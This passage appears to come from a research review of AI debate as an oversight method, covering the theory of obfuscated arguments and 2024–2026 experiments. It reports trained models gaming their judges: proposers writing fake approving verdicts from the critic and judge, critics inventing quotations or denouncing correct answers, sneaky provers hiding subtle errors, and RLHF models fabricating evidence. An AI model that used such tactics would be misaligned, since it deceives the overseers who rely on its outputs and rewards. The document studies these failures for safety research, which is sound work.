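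Bob has to state how the subclaims depend on each other, because ten independent claims with a 90% chance each would all be true 35% of the time, which contradicts his estimate of zero for the main claim. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem. An honest debater who knows that one of two claims is false cannot express this by giving each a 50% chance, so their rules let a debater's later answers depend on earlier ones.

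Now suppose that the main claim is true and Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true. Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 20%, which reduces Alice's starting reward by 0.008. If he then rates the subclaims honestly, he loses 0.08 in the comparison. He can avoid that by spreading his doubt evenly and giving each subclaim a probability of 92%, but then he loses 0.08 when the judge rules on any of them, so either way he loses ten times what he gained.

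Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a more practical example, in which Bob reviews a large code change written by Alice. Bob cannot find every bug, but he can ask for tests where bugs seem likely. Alice needs enough tests to show that her code probably works even if Bob doubts some of them. If her code fails in ways neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

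### The theorems and their conditions

The soundness theorem limits what Alice can gain from false answers. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward to no more than

(share of her answers that are correct) / ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims and η is a small margin of error.

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), however much computation Bob uses, if she can correctly answer every subclaim in a sufficiently stable argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is about 0.0039. An Alice whose answers are right only 60% of the time would get about 0.0023, plus the margin.

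Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these results to analyze a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. They prove that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at this equilibrium if the conditions hold for nearly all of them and η is small enough. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The soundness proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice can detect a systematic difference between his probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts them. After a limited number of adjustments, she can no longer distinguish his probabilities from the truth. The resulting Bob may still not know where the flaw is, but Alice cannot exploit his uncertainty.

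Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The bound on his size grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, and this factor exceeds a billion for ten subclaims. The bound also grows with 1/η², which is about 655 million if ρ is 4, there are three levels, and η is 1% of the honest reward. Real training might need far less, but "comparable" computation is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In *When Debate Fails*, an early attempt to train small models this way, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

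Under the stability condition, if each subclaim's probability is off by at most some amount, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount. This ρ is the same as Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity.

Alice needs only one stable argument, but if she has none, the protocol rejects her even when she is right. Completeness therefore requires a stable argument, but soundness does not. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, a claim has a stable argument when enough independent evidence supports it. They add that a human judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent, so this route to stability also depends on good judgement.

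Barnes wrote in a comment on the post that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, and that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given. She praised the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The 2026 revision has the same title, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

That revision, dated 23 July 2026, also corrects an error in the main theorem. The original version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, which don't depend on those answers. In the obfuscated example, the tenth subclaim has a marginal probability of 90%, but its conditional probability is zero if the first nine are true. A small change in one probability can therefore be a large change in the other. Chen,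 Li and Xun found the error and repaired the theorem. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post of June 2025 describes the original version.

### The same protocol with a biased judge

The correction changes which arguments count as stable, but the theorem still relies on the judge's answers at the leaves. To see what a bias would do, return to the false claim with one false subclaim among ten, and suppose that the judge would wrongly accept the false one. The judge now rules that every subclaim is true. Bob has three main options:

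- He gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, as before. Alice says that 90% is too low, the judge always agrees, and she earns 0.1.
- He still gives the main claim zero but predicts the judge's rulings and gives every subclaim 100%. His estimates now contradict each other, and Alice earns 0.1 from the comparison.
- He agrees that the false claim is true. Alice earns only the starting reward of 0.01.

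Bob does best by endorsing the falsehood. Alice then gets the same reward as she would for a true claim, whereas an honest answer would have earned her no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded, but here it would wrongly indicate success.

If Bob were told which subclaim is false and reported it honestly, he would do worse. He would give that subclaim a probability of zero, Alice would choose it, and he would lose a full point because of the judge's ruling. Correcting the judge would restore the original outcome, in which Alice gains nothing from the false claim. The protocol has therefore removed the advantage of an obfuscated argument but has not corrected the judge's bias.

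Charlie Steiner described this trap when he asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about judges who favour cheerful claims. Because Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, she can arrange for Bob to either disagree with the judge or contradict himself, as in the first two options above.

Irving replied that such a bias would spoil even a full examination of every branch. He thought a better protocol might handle some kinds of systematic error, and the 2026 paper lists this among its open problems. He was particularly worried about organisations that plan to use methods such as debate to supervise automated safety research, because people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

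## What models trained against learned judges have learned to do

The researchers who trained debaters in 2026 did not run the corrected-judge or informed-opponent test, but they described how their models won, which is often enough to predict how the tests would have turned out.

### Mathematics debates at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The same model played both proposer and critic, under different instructions. Each player reasoned in private, then wrote a response for the judge and the other player to read. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

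The judge was told to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In one set of runs, it read only the proposer's solution. In another, it also read a critique, which a penalty kept to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. A further run used no judge and instead rewarded the proposer for matching the reference answer, to show roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

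The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to detect hacking. MCC combines the number of correct answers that the judge accepts (TP) and rejects (FN) with the number of wrong answers that it accepts (FP) and rejects (TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The three invented judges below each rule on 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones.

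| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 65 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 0.47 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 70 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 10 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 35% | 0.19 |

The first two judges give nearly the same share of right verdicts, but the second judge's MCC is less than half the first's. The MCC is just as low for the judge who rejects nearly everything, so a falling MCC is not enough to identify which debater is exploiting the judge.

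The highest accuracy that the proposer reached on held-out problems was as follows.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

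They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without an opponent, the MCC fell steadily as accuracy declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed high for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task with no reference answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one would judge from the two extra points alone.

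Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so each step put less pressure on the proposer. But the runs did seem to plateau. When the team pitted proposers against critics from nearby points in training, neither side showed consistent progress after about 40% of the run. Hacking might still appear in a longer run.

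### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The proposer was told that an opponent called Bob would scrutinise its solution. In runs without an opponent, it learned to write Bob's and the judge's verdicts itself. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included this impersonation, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

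One published transcript concerns a counting problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, the boss puts nine letters on a pile in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. It assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary might have finished letter 9 already, or it might arrive later. If letters 2 and 5 are left, for example, there are four possible orders: 5, 2; 9, 5, 2; 5, 9, 2; and 5, 2, 9. Counting the possible orders for every set of remaining letters gives 704.

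After its calculation, the proposer added a passage in which "Bob" found no flaws and the "judge" called the logic clean, then several lines about being rewarded. The real judge accepted the answer. When the judge restated the argument, it put letter 9 last instead of first, which is one of the orders the proposer had missed, but it did not notice the discrepancy.

The hacking also carried over easily to new problems. The gap between training and held-out reward was much smaller with a learned judge than with reference answers, and this difference grew when the team trained on only a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes much the same errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Impersonation fits this explanation because it requires no knowledge of the problem. But an obfuscated argument needs subclaims that are specific to the question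 and that neither debater can settle, although a general method for finding such subclaims might carry over too.

Two other attempts to help the judge made matters worse. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. In another experiment, the proposer had to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary runs, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

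### What changed when a critic took part

With a critic in the game, the proposer did not develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main approaches. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often persuaded the judge. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

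In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the proposer. The critic behaved the same way when its instructions matched this incentive.

Some of the critiques were good. In one transcript, the proposer minimised an expression by finding the smallest value for which the derivative of a cubic had real roots. The critic replied that at this value the cubic itself has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. But in another transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution about logarithms misused the rule for geometric sequences, and the judge checked the steps and rejected the claim.

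These results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Accuracy collapsed, according to the accompanying post by Kenton and colleagues. The post reports that even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a flaw was catastrophic. It attributes the critic's advantage to moving second, since the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

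The post treats exploitation of the judge as the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. A drawback of the word limits is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The post compares the critic to a motivated defence lawyer who may argue a bad case, and accepts that the critic will sometimes lie, because only the proposer's opening answer reaches users. Accepting this is reasonable as long as the lies don't distort the reward for correct answers.

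### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem on its own. Without an opponent, the proposer exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the MCC, and letting the proposer rebut the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the stronger judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep it accurate.

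The critic facing the handicapped judge mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Almost all of its valid objections were to copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations of their own. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, perhaps because the proposer had contradicted the bluff.

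In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer, plan a subtle error in private and make it hard to detect. At first the errors were crude, and one proposer wrote, where the judge could see it, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then restored accuracy to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that it was easier to win by solving the problems than by hiding mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate deception, but a planted error does not make an argument obfuscated, because the proposer knows where the error is.

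### A critic that turned the judge against correct answers

In July 2026, another group published early results from a similar experiment with smaller models. Qwen3-30B played both debaters on the harder problems of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The group compared two forms of debate with two alternatives, training on reference answers and training a proposer without a critic. In the shorter form of debate, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the longer form, the proposer could answer the critique, and the critic then replied again.

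Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate did better than the proposer alone and worse than training on reference answers. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct proposals. The critic learned to call every proposal incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that a proposal looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

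Proposals could keep improving as long as correct ones still won more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepted only 15% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, correct proposals would still win three times as often. If the critic brought both rates down to zero, the proposer would have nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the preliminary Google DeepMind runs, where the critic won almost every time.

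The results come from a single random seed, and the group had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the proposer-only prompts. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems before training, and the experiment capped the model's private reasoning at 768 tokens. The accuracy comparison is therefore weak evidence that debate helps. The finding about the critic's behaviour is more reliable, since the behaviour also appeared with a second judge and resembles what the Google DeepMind critics did without word limits.

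### Choosing among samples instead of training

Both players change at once during training, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated their contributions in 2026 with best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one that scores highest. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and $500.

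Once all 50 solutions have scores, a formula gives the effect of best-of-N. The solution ranked *r*, counting up from the worst, is the best of *n* random draws with probability (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. The top solution has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and about 18% with ten. The group could apply the same calculation to critiques, favouring those that lowered the judge's score the most, and so increase the selection pressure on one player while holding the other fixed.

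Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the arguments for both sides, without private reasoning, and Qwen3.6-35B scored them with a single word. The main experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the formal language Lean from miniF2F.

Selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, even though the win rate rose. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique counteracted the judge's errors on the programs and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the proposer more thinking time helped more than debate.

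Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference on average. A prompted critic seemed to do nearly as well as an optimised one, but Arcadia Alignment warns that its method could miss a small benefit and may not have put enough pressure on the proposer for a better critic to matter. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques accounted for most of the gain from extra samples.

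This appears to conflict with the Google DeepMind results. In preliminary runs there, debate against a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic had to train alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because a proposer can learn which errors a fixed critic misses during a long training run, but not when the method only selects from 50 existing solutions. Best-of-N sampling also cannot find a trick that works across questions, such as impersonating the judge, unless the trick already appears among the samples.

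The results differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they gave a specific input on which the program failed. One wrong program was meant to calculate the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. For a star with two arms of length one, the program gives 6. An ordinary critique also calculated 6 and conceded that the formula fitted, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique said the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

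The true answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique gave an input on which the program does fail, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge apparently accepted the counterexample without checking the arithmetic, so it might also have accepted an invented counterexample to a correct program.

On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample to a wrong program. The program looks for the cheapest combination of two machine types that reaches a given capacity, using a search that works only if the cost falls and then rises. The critic correctly objected that rounding can break this pattern, but the program passed every example the critic tried. In one example, the target was 6 units, one machine type handled 2 units for a price of 3, and the other handled 3 units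 for a price of 4.

The program fails with the same machines and a target of 9. Three machines of the larger type would cost 12, but the search discards that option after comparing two others and returns 13. The critic knew what kind of flaw to look for and nearly exposed it, so the failure had more to do with a weak critic than with a flaw that nobody could find. Letting the critic reason in private might have been enough to expose the flaw. Without private reasoning, critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and Arcadia Alignment thinks this made the judge suspicious of the real one too.

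### Training the prover and the estimator

Unlike the other teams, Guan and Hou trained models on a protocol designed with obfuscation in mind, prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers and set the rewards to match the protocol's theory. The games consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning and instead ended in the exploited estimators and uninformative play mentioned earlier.

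Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, meaning that a game can have a good equilibrium that gradient-based training does not reach. That is a practical objection to the protocol, but it is little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a poorly trained estimator can lose because of ordinary mistakes and uninformative play involves no persuasive false argument.

### How the behaviours sort

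A false critique can win a debate just as a false solution can, and in that case the honest opponent is the proposer. The table gives the likely effect of each test on the behaviours described above.

| Behaviour | Setting | With a corrected judge | With an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer impersonates the judge or critic | No critic | Loses | Loses |
| Proposer relies on an unjustified shortcut | With or without a critic | Loses | Usually loses |
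| Critic overwhelms the judge with length | No word limit | Loses | Still wins, as the proposer cannot reply |
| Critic complains about ambiguous wording | Standard judge | Loses | Makes little difference, as it rarely wins |
| Critic invents quotations | Handicapped judge | Loses | Often loses if the proposer can reply |
| Critic denounces every proposal | Qwen debaters | Loses | Probably still wins, as the critic speaks last |
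| Proposer's program has a flaw that the critic cannot demonstrate | Best-of-N sampling | Loses | Loses |

Impersonation is the clearest case of an exploit that works only without a competent critic. An ordinary critic prevented it without being told where the mathematical error was. The critic's own tricks are harder to stop, partly because the rules often give the proposer no chance to answer them, even when it knows enough to do so.

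Every win in the table disappears when the judge is corrected, but the design of the experiments nearly guarantees that. The judge reads a complete solution and rules on the final answer to the original question, and no argument can defeat a judge who is right about that question. Even a judge who was right only about individual steps would catch most of the errors in these solutions, because the solutions are short and it reads every step. The mathematics and best-of-N experiments therefore could not have produced the usual sign of obfuscation, a false argument that beats a corrected judge.

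### Accusations that do not locate a flaw

The Qwen critic that rejected every proposal resembles an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, who can say only that the argument must be wrong somewhere. Its critiques labeled correct solutions incomplete or inadequate without identifying a false step.

A judge who can check only 20 of an argument's 1,024 leaf claims cannot tell whether such an accusation is justified. But a competition solution may have only 20 steps, and a capable judge can check them all and dismiss the accusation if they are correct. The Llama judge may have been too weak to do this. The same group also used Qwen3-30B as the judge, which could tell correct proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. It too rejected more correct proposals as the critic trained, though more slowly and less often than Llama. Since it had been able to judge the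 proposals well at first, the most likely explanation is that the critic's rhetoric overrode its own assessment.

Some vague objections are sincere. In one of the Google DeepMind runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic that if it could find no error, it should not call the solution correct, since it might have missed something, but should direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. In a published transcript, a critic did this before the handicapped judge, asking it to look carefully at the derivative of a function and at where the function rises and falls, without claiming that either was wrong. The proposer replied, accurately, that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

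An objection like that is useful only if critics raise it more often against wrong answers than against correct ones. Suppose a quarter of all answers are wrong, and an untrained critic objects to 90% of wrong answers but only 30% of correct ones. Hearing the objection should then raise the judge's estimate that the answer is wrong from 25% to 50%. If training leads the critic to object to 95% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, the estimate should rise only to 26%. A sensible judge would then disregard the objection, even when an honest critic has good reason to make it.

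The July group suggests penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. On short mathematics problems, penalising objections that the critic cannot substantiate seems fair, since real flaws can usually be pointed out. But the same penalty would also apply to an honest critic who correctly says that an obfuscated argument contains an error the critic cannot find.

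## Wrong answers that are hard to refute

In some experiments, a capable person or model failed to refute a wrong answer. This is closer to obfuscation than anything the trained debaters did, but it doesn't show that the argument was obfuscated. People miss ordinary errors when they are short of time, and an opposing model may not object because it rates the answer as correct.

### Errors that people missed in a few minutes

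In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and another to write programs for APPS, a collection of coding problems.

For the passages, the reward came from a model that predicts human ratings. The team tried two such models, one trained on ratings of arguments about these kinds of passages and the other on the general preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the team's evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

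Thirty-five people then judged answers about the passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
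|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more accurate. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, so the direction of these changes matters more than their exact size.

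On the passages, the trained model invented more believable quotations and statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes ended up defending the other. An opponent could expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. Some arguments instead relied on subtle errors about cause and effect, which would be harder to identify.

The trained model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators tried. In one published example, its wrong program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's wrong program passed 58.3%. People easily found the error in the original model's program but approved the trained model's. A single test drawn at random from the benchmark would have exposed the trained model's program about 73% of the time, and three would have exposed it about 98% of the time. Unlike an obfuscated argument,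 this program would rarely pass a few random checks, though it passed the simple tests that people tend to try.

A copy of the trained model might also have missed these errors, though perhaps because it did not know the outputs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on these outputs. That is only weak evidence about what the model knew, since a probe can fail for other reasons.

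The experiment had no critic, so it did not measure whether an equally able opponent could locate the errors. Wen and colleagues called for tests of critiques and debate on misleading errors like these. They also found that people were much less likely to accept wrong outputs from a model trained on the true labels than from one trained on the imitation ratings, which suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

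In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions from QuALITY. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters at an earlier stage of training. Training a single advocate with no opponent produced no such gain. But judges were almost as accurate, at around 77%, when they read two opposing arguments written independently. Either the debaters were not really refuting each other or their refutations did not help the judge, so the improvement is not evidence that debaters were finding flaws in each other's arguments.

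The Google DeepMind mathematics runs are more informative on this point because the critic and proposer were the same model. The critic's success suggests that an equally able opponent can expose many of the errors that training against a learned judge produces.

### Flaws that a small verifier missed

Researchers can also train a model to be wrong on purpose. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. A prover wrote solutions and earned reward for correct and convincing ones in a "helpful" role, or for wrong and convincing ones in a "sneaky" role. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing the solutions were. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

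In each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers as labels, and then trained a new prover against that verifier. Sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw such as turning a phrase in the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging the sneaky ones as the rounds went on, but this comes from a pilot study that the paper describes as potentially flawed.

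An obfuscated argument contains a small flaw among sound steps, but these solutions were short enough to read in full. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 score small portions of each solution for validity. Over the rounds, the average score of the sneaky solutions rose while the lowest score stayed very low. They take this as a sign that GPT-4 could still detect the flaw.

This is the closest either experiment came to testing an equally able opponent. A critic that can score every portion can point to the lowest-scoring one. This would work in a debate only if the real mistake got the lowest score and no portion of a correct solution scored as low.

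Retraining also made the verifiers harder to fool. The team tried three kinds of reward for producing convincing errors, but none led to an exploit within 8,000 training steps after the initial round against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. If a judge that small can learn to reject the errors, an opponent as able as the prover can probably find them. But the verifiers learned from known answers, which are not available for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

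A correct argument can also be hard to check. When the team trained a prover only to reach correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions. A debater trained this way could lose while defending the truth, even against an opponent with no clever argument.

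### A critic that knew the verdict but struggled to convince the judge

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues most resembles obfuscation. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. One version rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and the other rewarded it when its argument led the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly accurately in the first version but improved only slowly in the second.

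An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would have the same trouble, because it could identify the conclusion as false but not show why. But Kenton and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may change its initial verdict too rarely. They did not analyse the critiques in detail and left the cause for future work. They also warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable.

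Noise alone could slow learning considerably, even if every critique identified the right flaw. Suppose one style of critique persuades the judge 30% of the time and a better one 35%. With eight votes on each critique, as in the main runs, it would take roughly 90 critiques of each style to clearly distinguish the difference from chance.

A critic can also classify a solution correctly without locating its error, by solving the problem in private and comparing the answers. In the problem about the secretary's letters, a critic that works out 704 can reject the proposer's 128 before reading any of the argument, but it may still need to find the mistaken assumption about letter 9.

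Finding that assumption might not settle the verdict, because the judge rules on the final answer. A solution with a false step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that accepts the objection may have to solve the problem itself before voting. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than recognising a local error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

The convincing task also included correct solutions, which the critic had to defend if the judge was inclined to reject them. A judge that is hard to persuade would slow progress on those too. A hidden flaw cannot explain slow progress on a short solution that has no flaw, so separate learning curves for correct and wrong solutions would help distinguish these two explanations.

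Researchers could decide the matter by measuring how often the critic can name the first false step in a solution it has correctly classified as wrong. Experts would mark that step beforehand. In a 20-step solution, random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. If the critic named the step 80% of the time and the judge still ruled the wrong way, the problem would lie with the judge or the voting rule. Asking the judge about that one step, instead of the final answer, would show which.

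A critic that recognised wrong solutions but did no better than guessing at which step was wrong would have the kind of ignorance that obfuscation requires. But a critic that cannot find a flaw among 20 steps may simply be weak, so someone would still have to check whether more effort helped.

### Too little room to reply

A debater can also know exactly what is wrong but lack the room to explain it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of debate that captures, among other things, the incentive to avoid losing by stalling.

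In their model, the world is a list of facts, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater answers a question with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time, for *N* turns each. The model leaves out lies, on the grounds that an opponent would point them out and the judge could check. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on the facts it has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

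Kovařík and Carey prove that such a debate favours the truth if the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, because an honest debater can then reveal all of them without the opponent's help.

To see how stalling works, suppose two debaters disagree about whether an odd number of ten fair coins landed heads, and the true answer is yes. A judge that has seen nine of the coins still considers both answers equally likely. If each debater has ten turns, the honest one reveals every coin and wins.

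If each debater has only five turns, they can reveal all ten coins only if both cooperate. The dishonest debater can talk about irrelevant facts instead. The judge's estimate then stays at 0.5, which is equally far from both answers, and the model breaks the tie at random. Stalling therefore gives the dishonest debater an even chance of winning a debate it would otherwise certainly lose.

The honest debater has nothing left to discover here and the judge makes no mistakes, so correcting the judge or giving the honest debater more information wouldn't change the result. A few extra turns would. Extra turns help much less against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater may have to check most of the leaf claims.

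Space also runs out when a false claim takes fewer words to make than to rebut. If a debater can state three false claims in 20 words each and each rebuttal takes 60 words, a 150-word reply can rebut only two. This matters most when the claims are separate pieces of evidence, because if the conclusion depends on all three, one rebuttal is enough.

The critics in the mathematics debates were limited to 150 words. A critic could easily give one of the orders missing from the secretary solution within that limit. Deriving the correct total of 704 would take more space, and the judge might want to see the derivation because the verdict depends on the answer.

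Even so, there is little sign that the word limit allowed many wrong answers to survive. Kenton and colleagues found similar training dynamics and peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. If lack of space had been a serious problem, the longer critiques should have done noticeably better. They may have explained more errors, but critics also became more aggressive at 150 words, which may have offset the benefit. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so reading that reasoning would show whether the critic had found a flaw but failed to explain it.

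### Critics that did not notice the error

In other cases, the opponent does not realise that there is anything to refute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic choose whether to agree with the proposer. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family and gave them 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which test abstract reasoning. They did not train any of the models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

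They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings, though in one of them the gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Judges in these three pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate made no clear difference in the other two.

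When critics were mistaken, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than objected to a correct one, especially on the puzzles.

In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. Among the verdicts it got right, the gpt-oss-20B judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it often just summarised the two positions.

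Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, partly because they take the theory to assume one argument and one rebuttal. Prover-estimator debate can continue through many levels of subclaims, so that description of it is inaccurate. The concern still has little bearing on these results, because most of the mistaken critics did not know there was a flaw to look for.

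*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the judges depended on the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The team thinks that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking the solution for itself, although it was told to check.

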